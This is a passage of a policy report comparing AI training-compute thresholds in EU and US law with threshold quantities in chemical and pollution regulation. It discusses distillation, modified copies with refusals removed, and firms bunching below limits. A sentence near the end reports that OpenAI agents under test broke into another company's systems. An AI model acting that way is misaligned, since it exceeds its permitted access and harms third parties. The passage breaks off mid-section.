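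### The marks in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, at two levels. According to *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, and current to July 2026, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

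The Act gives no compute figure for the lower level. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission had earlier proposed 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised the figure because most of its examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profits.

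Above the lower mark, a developer has to do five things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

A developer who releases the model and its weights for free under an open licence needs only the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption ends at the upper compute threshold.

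The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the law requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million. A federal executive order of October 2023 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for requiring reports to the government on training runs, security and risk management. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

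The three compute thresholds cover very different numbers of models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and no known model exceeded 10²⁶. For the 10²³ threshold, Epoch AI counted at least 201 models and another 126 that might qualify, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

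### An 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the approximation in the first section, which the Commission's guidelines also use, this takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

| Rule | Mark | The example's compute, relative to the mark | Duties that this model triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 7.2 times | Copyright policy and training summary; documentation and an EU representative too, unless the open-licence exemption applies |
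| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 7.2% | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 0.72% | None |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | 0.72% | None, even while the order was in force |

The developer would have to explain what text it used to train the model, but it wouldn't have to test whether the model helps with fraud or hacking, or whether it refuses harmful requests. A person who downloads the finished model and runs it on a laptop doesn't become its provider, and so doesn't take on this duty to explain.

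An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A model at Puri's limit of 30 billion parameters would need 56 trillion. The longest training run among the examples in the Commission's guidelines used 36 trillion tokens. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would still take only 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some capable small models fall below even the lower threshold. One example in the guidelines is an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. It is probably Phi-3, the Microsoft model that performs about as well as GPT-3.5. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

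The guidelines allow exceptions. A model below 10²³ still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and a model above it doesn't count if it can only do a narrow task such as transcribing speech. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The power to designate a model

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer then has the same duties as if the model had exceeded the threshold, and must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

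This power is poorly suited to small models. To be designated, a model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission says it expects that level to rise over time. A small model in 2027 with the capabilities of the best 2025 models would be far behind the most advanced models of its time, so it wouldn't qualify on capability, even if those capabilities were just as harmful as in 2025.

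The word "impact" gives the Commission more discretion. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach, so the Commission might be able to designate a modest model that a manufacturer has installed on hundreds of millions of phones. A copy with a few thousand downloads and its refusals removed would be harder to designate on this basis. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute, so a small model would usually score low on at least the first.

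### Biological models

The revoked US order had a second threshold, of 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Three of the four DNA and protein models compared in the previous section are clearly above it. The larger Evo 2 used over 22 times that much compute, ESM3 about 11 times and ESMC 6B about 2.4 times, while the smaller Evo 2 was almost exactly at the threshold. The developers of the first three would have had to report to the government if they had trained these models while the order applied.

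EU law has no equivalent. The Commission's lower threshold is also 10²³ FLOP, but it applies only to models that generate language, or images or video from text. In the guidelines' example, a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose because it produces none of these and has a narrow use. The same reasoning seems to exclude a model that writes DNA. The designation power would not apply to such a model either, because it covers only general-purpose models.

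Other parts of the AI Act apply based on what a system is for, regardless of its training compute. The clearest example is a new ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The ban covers companies that market a system for making such images or without reasonable measures to prevent them, and deployers who use a system to make them. A small image model like the one behind DeepNude would fall far below any compute threshold, but the ban would apply to a company that sold it.

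### How distillation changes the count

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote in early 2025, it was unclear whether a developer had to count the compute behind a model it reused. The Commission's guidelines answered most of the question that July. For the 10²⁵ mark they treat four kinds of compute differently:

- The compute that trained the teacher doesn't count.
- The compute that the teacher spends on writing training data for the student counts if the data are not public. Answers that the developer generated and then threw away count too.
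- The same work doesn't count if the data are publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell them from other public text.
- If the student starts from an existing model's weights, the compute that trained those weights counts.

At the 10²³ mark the count is narrower and includes only compute that directly changes the model's parameters.

The 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 shows how these rules work. The table assumes that the Qwen model it started from was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and that R1's 800,000 samples averaged 10,000 tokens each. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. The figure for R1 is an upper limit because R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, comes from Rahman.

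| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training the original Qwen model | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| R1 writing the samples | At most 1.1 × 10²² | Yes, unless the samples are public |
| Training the student on the samples once | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | Yes |

The student's training compute totals about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all of it from the original Qwen model. Adding DeepSeek-V3's would bring the total to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under half the threshold, and R1's reinforcement learning would add some more. In this case, the teacher was trained so efficiently that counting its compute would not have put the student over the threshold.

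The rule matters more when the teacher is above the threshold. Rahman reports Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the EU counted all of GPT-5's compute toward its students, every one of them would be presumed to pose a systemic risk, however small and weak it was. This is a good reason not to add the teacher's whole compute to the student's. In California, GPT-5 and the 8-billion-parameter model together would still fall below the threshold, at about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

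Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten, and they recommend that regulators take this saving into account. Multiplying the training compute of the 8-billion-parameter example by ten gives 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still below the EU's upper threshold. With the same adjustment, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would come to 2.7 × 10²⁵ and be covered. The adjustment would cover some of the largest small models but few that run on an ordinary laptop.

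Counting the compute behind a teacher's written answers is also difficult when another company owns the teacher. Anthropic says Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba couldn't accurately calculate the compute behind them because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size. My guesses of 2,000 tokens per exchange and a trillion parameters used for every token give a total of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. On those assumptions, even the largest known campaign would add compute equal to only 6% of the EU's upper threshold. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked that developers not have to track this compute.

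The rules may apply differently to a company that distils its own flagship model. The guidelines list distillation and quantisation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they treat everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model. On this reading, a developer that compresses its own systemic-risk model has all the same duties for the compressed version. It is less clear whether those duties carry over when the company trains the student model from scratch, since the student then has its own initial training run.

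### Modified copies

Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only after using more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk, according to Freshfields, a law firm. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that someone who modifies an ordinary model past the limit has to document only the change. Someone who does the same to a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties that apply to such models.

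For the 8-billion-parameter example, a third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. Someone who removed its refusals by training it on 10 million tokens of compliant answers would use about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one part in 500,000 of the limit. People who publish such copies on Hugging Face would not become providers under this rule unless they did vastly more training than removing refusals requires. Compressing a model to 4 bits can require no training.

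Distillation into an existing model can also use far less than a third of that model's original training compute. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model, generating the samples and training the student together took less than 1% of the compute used to train the original Qwen model. DeepSeek would therefore not have become a provider under the one-third rule, although the student came fairly close to R1 on competition mathematics.

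The European Commission defends the high limit by arguing that most companies that adapt a model should be able to do so without a provider's paperwork. A hospital training a model on its own terminology is more typical than someone removing refusals, and a rule that covered both would mostly burden organizations like the hospital. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold for the US order, 15% of the original compute, because fine-tuning improved performance by a statistically significant 2% or so once it reached 14.4%. Even this threshold would miss nearly all modified copies, and the amount of training is a very poor indicator of whether a change removed a safeguard.

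### Compute spent on answers

Thresholds based on training compute also don't count the compute a model uses after release. A model can use more of this compute to do better on a hard problem, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary arrangements, and found that none imposes any duty based on this compute.

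Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how the two kinds of compute add up:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of training compute + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra compute per answer

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that spends 10,000 times the usual compute on each answer would perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, if each tenfold increase in compute per answer helps as much as a 10⁰·⁷-fold (about fivefold) increase in training compute. Earlier research put that exponent between 0.5 and 1, and 0.7 is near the middle.

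The 8-billion-parameter example would need the equivalent of about 14 times more training compute (1.14 orders of magnitude) to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. By Ord's rule, making up this difference takes about 43 times the usual compute per answer, with a range of 14 to 190 times. A 500-token answer would grow to about 21,500 tokens, which the graphics card in the earlier cost example would generate in less than two and a half minutes at 150 tokens per second.

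This figure is only a guide. The formula is a rough average from research on other models, and Ord warns against relying on it too much. He also warns that many methods reach a plateau, after which more compute doesn't help. Extra compute helps most where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and some programming.

Ord also argues that this trend makes open-weight models less dangerous in one way. The developer pays for training, and anyone who downloads the model gets the resulting ability free, but when ability comes from long reasoning, users have to pay for the computing behind each answer. A criminal with one graphics card could wait a few minutes for one hard answer but couldn't produce such answers for thousands of victims at once.

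Counting this compute toward the legal threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how each person uses the model. Ord suggests a second threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter example would still be slightly below it. Regulators could instead impose duties on the companies that run models. Ansari judges that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 possible measures, but those ratings are for large commercial providers. The measures are less effective when people run models on their own hardware.

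### Is compute still a useful filter?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarizes her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Hooker's observation that many techniques greatly improve performance without adding to the training compute count. California's governor raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He asked whether a law should be based on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

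Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. As Ord describes their case, a threshold lets a government single out the few systems that could be dangerous and leave the great majority alone. Developers plan their compute before training, so they know then whether a model will exceed the threshold, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but prefers it because it combines model size and amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

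The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because a threshold meant to identify frontier developers doesn't have to catch every harmful model. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP identifies those developers reasonably well, and the exemption of small developers is deliberate. Hooker's criticism is strongest for harms that don't require a frontier model, such as persuasive political messages and fake nudes, because a compute threshold gives almost no information about which models can produce them.

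Lowering the compute threshold far enough to include such models would extend the EU's upper-tier duties to hundreds of models, most of them harmless, and to many developers who can't afford evaluation teams. The money this would take might be better spent on rules about particular uses, such as the ban on sexual images, or on triggers based on what a model can do. An early draft of SB 1047 tried to combine compute with capability by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, regardless of how much compute its own training used.

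A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two opposite ways. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so more and more models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of this improvement ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would come within the 8-billion-parameter example's compute budget in eight months to two and a half years. A regulator would therefore need to raise the threshold to keep pace with the frontier, but lower it to keep covering a particular danger. The Act lets the Commission change the figure but has no formula for doing so.

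The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos also quote, warns that a threshold encourages developers to stay below it without making their models less dangerous. This would be a form of bunching, which researchers have looked for among firms subject to environmental law. Training compute alone can't prove that a developer was avoiding the threshold, since small models are also cheaper to run. Regulators would also have trouble detecting bunching, because the EU accepts compute estimates with a 30% error margin, and Ansari's hardware study finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report.

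### Proposals for much lower limits

Scher and colleagues (2025) have proposed an international agreement with limits low enough to affect some small models. It would ban initial training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³, and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are NVIDIA data-centre chips. The 8-billion-parameter model would be legal but monitored. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and be illegal.

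The hardware limit is meant to stop developers from hiding a large training run by dividing it among many small sites. Rahman simulated this in 2026 and concluded that a well-funded developer could still exceed the agreement's training limit, and the EU's and California's thresholds, with hardware below the registration limit. This is a forecast based on published experiments at smaller scales. Rahman proposes making owners register clusters with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of computing power.

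Most small models don't need such a scheme to avoid the rules, because their ordinary training already uses less compute than the EU's and California's upper thresholds. Barnett, Rahman's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett also says that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The proposed agreement would let people keep running existing models, including the copies already on their machines.

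## How chemical plants respond to threshold quantities

Chemical and pollution laws have used thresholds for decades, and several studies have found firms clustering just below them. Some of these firms removed a hazard, while others changed little except their legal status, and official records often don't show which happened. The best studies cover pollution and spills, so they are only indirect evidence about stocks of dangerous chemicals.

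### Lists, quantities and a general duty

Two American agencies regulate chemical accidents by listing substances and setting a threshold quantity for each. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers through its process safety management standard. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding public through its Risk Management Program. *Disproportionate Environmental Risks* (Cook, Guignet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EPA program covers almost 12,000 sites and 140 substances, and that close to 150 million people live within three miles of a covered site. Site owners must take steps to prevent accidents and send the authorities a plan that lists the site's accidents over the previous five years.

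The EU's equivalent is the Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. It has two tiers. Lower-tier operators must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also write a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan.

| Rule | Chlorine | Anhydrous ammonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSHA process safety management | 1,500 lb (0.7 tonnes) | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) |
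| EPA Risk Management Program | 2,500 lb (1.1 tonnes) | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) |
| Seveso, lower tier | 10 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Seveso, upper tier | 25 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The European thresholds for these two chemicals are much higher, but they are harder to avoid by holding a little of everything. An operator who is below every individual threshold must still add up the fractions:

*q*<sub>1</sub> / *Q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> / *Q*<sub>2</sub> + … ≥ 1

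Here *q* is the amount of each substance on the site and *Q* is its threshold. If the sum reaches 1, the site is covered. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both lower-tier thresholds, but its sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it belongs in the lower tier. With the upper-tier thresholds, the sum is 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365. The operator does this calculation separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, so a poison doesn't count towards the total for explosives. Amounts at or below 2% of a threshold don't count if they are stored where they couldn't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

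EPA's programme has no such sum. A site with 2,400 pounds of chlorine and 9,900 pounds of ammonia is at 96% of one threshold and 99% of the other, and the programme covers neither. (The EU's compute threshold for AI also treats each model separately.)

Some American thresholds depend on location as well as quantity. Under a Clean Water Act rule, an operator may need a plan for a worst-case spill if the site holds at least 1,000 times a substance's "reportable quantity" and is within half a mile of navigable water or a channel leading to it. The operator must then check whether the site meets one of several criteria for substantial harm. In October 2026 EPA postponed the deadline for these plans from June 2027 to June 2030, according to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026).

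In the United States, the Clean Air Act also has a general duty clause with no threshold quantity. Anyone who owns or operates a site with extremely hazardous substances, whether or not the substances are on EPA's list, must identify the hazards, take steps to prevent releases and limit the consequences of any that happen.

An owner with 2,400 pounds of chlorine therefore still has a legal duty to keep it safely. But the owner doesn't have to send EPA a plan, so the agency may not know the chlorine is there until it leaks. Inspectors rarely visit even the registered sites. According to a government report cited by Cook and colleagues, EPA inspected about 2% of them in 2019. At that rate, the average site would be inspected once every 50 years. Florida, which runs the programme itself, inspects an average of 12% of its sites a year.

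### Removing a hazard or just getting below the threshold

If a site's stock of a chemical falls below the threshold, the process that uses it is no longer covered. The owner must then update the site's risk management plan within six months, or deregister if this was the only covered process, according to EPA's *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity*.

The reduction in hazard can range from slight to complete. The table shows four hypothetical wastewater plants that disinfect with chlorine. Chlorine comes in 150-pound cylinders, 2,000-pound containers and railway tank cars that hold up to 180,000 pounds.

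| What the owner does | Chlorine before | Chlorine after | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinfects with ultraviolet light | 4,000 lb | None | 100% |
| Replaces a tank car with one container | 180,000 lb | 2,000 lb | 99% |
| Keeps one container where there were two | 4,000 lb | 2,000 lb | 50% |
| Keeps 16 cylinders where there were 17 | 2,550 lb | 2,400 lb | 6% |

All four plants leave EPA's programme. The plant whose owner gave up chlorine is now inherently safer in Kletz's sense, and the one whose owner replaced the tank car comes close. The plant that went from two containers to one has halved its stock, but a leak from the remaining container could be as bad as before. EPA's worst-case calculation uses the largest single vessel, which hasn't changed. The owner who gave up one cylinder no longer has the programme's duties but has made the plant almost no safer.

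Even removing a chemical completely may not eliminate the danger, because the owner might switch to an unlisted hazardous one. In the EPA workshop proceedings *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), Kraft, Abel and Stephan mention this concern about a related disclosure programme.

### Sites that left the Risk Management Program

EPA asks owners who deregister to give a reason. Orum added up the answers in a 2022 comment to the agency, and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) quotes the totals as of October 2016.

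| Reason given | Sites | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No longer used any regulated substance | 1,998 | 27% |
| Closed | 1,888 | 25% |
| Cut stocks below the threshold | 1,215 | 16% |
| Other | 934 | 12% |
| No answer | 1,470 | 20% |

More owners reported giving up regulated substances than reported cutting their stocks below the threshold. This is encouraging because it suggests many departures removed a listed hazard from the site. But some of the 1,998 may have switched to something unlisted, and 32% of all owners answered "other" or did not answer.

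The 1,215 can't be treated as avoiders either. The form didn't record how much they had held before or how much they kept, so replacing a tank car would look the same as removing one cylinder. Some owners may have cut their stocks because they had lost customers or found a supplier who delivered more often. To count the owners who acted because of the threshold, a researcher would need to know what they would have done without it.

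The usual test for bunching is also hard to apply because EPA's register contains only sites above the threshold. For chlorine, a researcher could check whether unusually few sites hold just over the 2,500-pound threshold, but not whether many hold just under it. Emergency-planning inventories could help, since owners generally have to report chlorine in them from 100 pounds. Cook and colleagues also note that Delaware has lower thresholds for many chemicals. If plants there cluster just below Delaware's thresholds and plants in neighbouring states don't, the thresholds are probably the cause.

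### Releases that disappeared from the records in Massachusetts

Lori Snyder of Harvard had better information for her study in the same workshop proceedings. She studied the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register of factories' toxic chemical releases. A factory has to report on a chemical only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. If its use falls to 9,000 pounds, its releases disappear from the register, and anyone who adds up the figures will count them as zero.

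Unlike the national register, Massachusetts collects data on how much of each chemical factories use, and a factory that stops reporting on a chemical can say why. Between 1990 and 1999, 1,092 factories filed 23,200 reports, and in 3,758 cases a factory reported on a chemical one year but not the next. The factory gave a reason in 1,271 of these cases. In 844 of those, or 66%, it was still using the chemical but in amounts below the threshold. In 19%, it said that it hadn't used the chemical that year, had replaced it or had eliminated it.

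Snyder then used a statistical model to estimate the reasons for the cases without an answer, based on the factory's industry, its releases, the year and how far its use had been from the threshold. The model put 72% of these cases in the group still using the chemical.

The remaining question was how much these factories went on releasing. Snyder considered three possibilities:

- They released nothing. Users of the register make this assumption when they add up its figures, and it makes the whole reported fall real.
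- Their releases continued along the trend of earlier years.
- They released as much as in their last report, every year from then on. On this assumption, about 40% of the reported fall in Massachusetts was an artefact of the threshold.

The 40% is therefore a worst case, and probably too high. Suppose a factory used 12,000 pounds of a solvent and released 1,200, then cut its use to 9,000. If releases fell in proportion, it would now release 900 pounds. The true fall would be 300 pounds, but the register would show a fall of 1,200 and the worst-case calculation would count none.

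The threshold also made comparisons between factories less reliable. A researcher who sorted the Massachusetts factories into four equal groups by their releases could put up to 45% of them in the wrong group.

Snyder's evidence about motives is weaker. Factories close to the threshold were more likely to drop below it, which fits with deliberate avoidance. But a factory that uses 10,500 pounds can also fall below 10,000 after a slightly bad year, while one that uses 100,000 can't. The factories that answered the question also differed somewhat from the others by industry and year, so the estimates for the missing answers may be off. The study does establish that reported releases can fall much more than actual ones, whatever the factories intended.

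### Bunching below air-pollution limits

In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) could study plants both above and below a threshold. The Clean Air Act sets stricter rules for "major sources", normally plants with the potential to emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The threshold is 25 tons in some heavily polluted areas and 10 in the Los Angeles region's air district. Major sources must meet tighter emission standards and renew their permits more often, and in polluted areas they may have to pay for emission reductions elsewhere.

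The researchers collected permits for 46,348 facilities in nine states, about half of them in Illinois. They found a large cluster of plants just below the threshold and a shortage just above it, whereas the number should change smoothly if the threshold had no effect. They then fitted a model in which an owner compares the cost of being a major source with the profit lost by staying small. They estimated that being a major source isn't worth it until a plant's potential emissions reach about 124 tons, so an owner who would otherwise choose 110 tons does better to stop at 100.

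Plants that stay below the threshold also get less attention from regulators. Ozaltun and colleagues combined eight kinds of enforcement, including inspections, tests and penalties, into one index. The index was half a standard deviation higher for major sources.

The same pattern appears at 10, 25 and 100 tons, which is strong evidence that a threshold can change what firms do. It is less clear whether the air gets cleaner. Potential to emit is an engineering calculation that depends on a plant's design, its pollution controls and any legal limit on its hours. Plants near the threshold emitted only about a fifth of their potential. An owner could therefore lower the calculated figure by promising not to run at night, even if the plant never had. Other owners may have installed filters or built smaller plants, which does reduce pollution.

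The researchers describe many firms as shrinking to avoid regulation, but their work was still in progress in September 2025, and they had yet to publish estimates of what would happen if every plant, or none, were classed as a major source. Their study also covers routine emissions rather than stored chemicals. A plant can more easily adjust its potential emissions on paper than the amount of chlorine in its tanks, so chemical stocks might show less bunching, or at least more of the bunching might reflect physical changes.

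### Scores for chemical spills

Massachusetts also provides the clearest case of a number changing while the hazard stayed the same. Whoever is responsible for contaminated land there must hire a licensed contractor to assess it. Until 2014, the contractor scored the site's danger to people and nature, and that score largely decided how closely the state supervised the clean-up. The client therefore had a reason to want a low score.

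Marion and West (2024), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, found far more scores just below the thresholds than a smooth distribution would produce. They estimated that with a smooth distribution, the number of sites under the stricter form of oversight would have been more than 20% higher. Among sites close enough to the main threshold for a contractor to move them across it, about 40% had scores that had moved down to the favourable side.

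One part of the scoring sheet let contractors adjust a site's score on their own judgement. They rarely did so except when the site would otherwise have landed in a stricter category. Without these adjustments, 13% more sites would have come under the stricter oversight.

Sites just below the main threshold were less likely to get a permanent clean-up that left no significant risk, and their owners more often restricted how people could use the land instead. These lower scores were also more common in poorer neighbourhoods and in those where fewer residents were white. It is unclear how much of the difference in clean-ups came from weaker supervision, because sites that contractors had moved below the threshold may have been harder to clean than others with the same score.

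After Massachusetts stopped using the scores to classify sites in 2014, the share in the most favourable category dropped substantially. This supports the view that contractors had been adjusting the scores. Marion and West also describe research in India where auditors hired by factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. When an experiment gave the auditors reasons to tell the truth, their reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

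A spill score is a judgement, so an owner can skew it without lying more easily than the weight of a chemical stock. Estimates of an AI model's training compute probably fall in between, since developers calculate them with some margin for error. In all these cases, the threshold works better if someone other than the regulated party can check the number.

### West Fertilizer

The worst recent American example of missing coverage was the explosion at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas, though the plant had not stayed below a threshold. A fire broke out there on 17 April 2013, and about 20 minutes later some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the US Chemical Safety Board.

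The site held two dangerous chemicals, anhydrous ammonia and ammonium nitrate. Three sets of rules that might have made a difference did not apply to the ammonium nitrate:

- EPA's Risk Management Program covered the ammonia. It didn't cover the ammonium nitrate, which wasn't on EPA's list, so no quantity of it would have counted.
- OSHA's process safety management standard didn't list this kind of ammonium nitrate either. It did list ammonia, but OSHA exempted retailers, and the company sold its products to farmers.
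- No fire code applied. Texas had no statewide code, and the county hadn't adopted one.

Other rules did apply. An older OSHA standard on explosives set requirements for storing ammonium nitrate, but OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985. Federal security rules required the company to report the chemical to the Department of Homeland Security, which it hadn't done, though it had told state and local emergency planners. The general duty clause isn't limited to listed chemicals, so it could arguably have covered the ammonium nitrate. But such a duty is harder to enforce before an explosion than after one, because no plan or inspection draws attention to the danger beforehand.

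Lowering EPA's thresholds would therefore have made no difference at West. The agency would have had to add ammonium nitrate to its list and set a low enough threshold for it. The Seveso directive does list ammonium nitrate, but for fertiliser that passes a detonation test, the lower tier starts at 1,250 tonnes. The store at West held about 40 to 60 tons, so a European store of that size would probably have been exempt too.

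President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules later that year. EPA tightened its programme in 2017, the first Trump administration withdrew many of the changes in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and extended them in 2024 (Mondaq, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, 2026; Holland & Knight, *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, 2026). None of these changes added ammonium nitrate to the programme's list.

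### EPA's 2026 proposal

On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule, and it took comments until 10 April. Mondaq reported in January that the agency expected to publish a final rule in late 2026. The change still appears to be a proposal. Several of the 2024 requirements will start on 10 May 2027 unless EPA finalizes the change first.

One part of EPA's proposal addresses the gap in Orum's figures by adding questions to the deregistration form about the safer technologies and alternatives a departing site has used. The agency hopes to learn which changes made processes safer and whether other plants could copy them. The answers could distinguish the plant that switched to ultraviolet light from the one that removed a cylinder, particularly if the form also asked for the amounts before and after.

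The new questions would be optional, because an owner who deregisters is no longer subject to the programme's other rules. One owner in five left the existing question about reasons blank, and Massachusetts factories answered their optional question only about a third of the time. An owner who has replaced chlorine has more reason to answer than one who has cut the stock by 6%, so the answers would probably make the departures look safer than they were.

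The rest of the proposal could give owners less reason to get below a threshold, because it would lower the cost of staying above one. EPA estimates that the proposal would save industry about $235 million a year, or roughly $20,000 for each covered site. Savings would vary widely between sites, since most would come from dropping requirements that petroleum, coal and chemical manufacturers study safer technologies and adopt some of them. Only newly covered processes would need such a study. Owners who stayed above a threshold would therefore also have less reason to look for inherently safer designs.

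EPA cites a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023 to support its case, according to Holland & Knight. Snyder's problem could affect these figures too, because a site that deregisters generally stops reporting accidents to the programme. But the register has shrunk from about 15,000 sites when the programme began to almost 12,000, a much smaller decline over a longer period, so departures alone probably don't explain the 45% fall in accidents unless the sites that left were unusually accident-prone.

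The agency also expects some owners to manipulate a threshold based on income rather than the quantity of chemicals held. Retailers are exempt for flammable fuels if more than half their income comes from direct sales to end users, and the proposal would let them calculate this share over a calendar year, a fiscal year or the previous 12 months. EPA would make each retailer keep its choice for at least three years to prevent what it calls "gamesmanship of time periods".

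## Many small sites against a few large ones

A rule that applies only above a threshold gives firms a reason to keep a chemical at many small sites instead of one large one. Splitting the stock lowers the expected harm only if large accidents are disproportionately harmful and the small sites together don't have many more accidents than the large one would. The case for dispersing AI models is weaker, because every copy of a model has all of the original's abilities. But concentration has dangers too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

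### When splitting a stock helps

Suppose an accident that releases a quantity *Q* of a chemical does this much harm:

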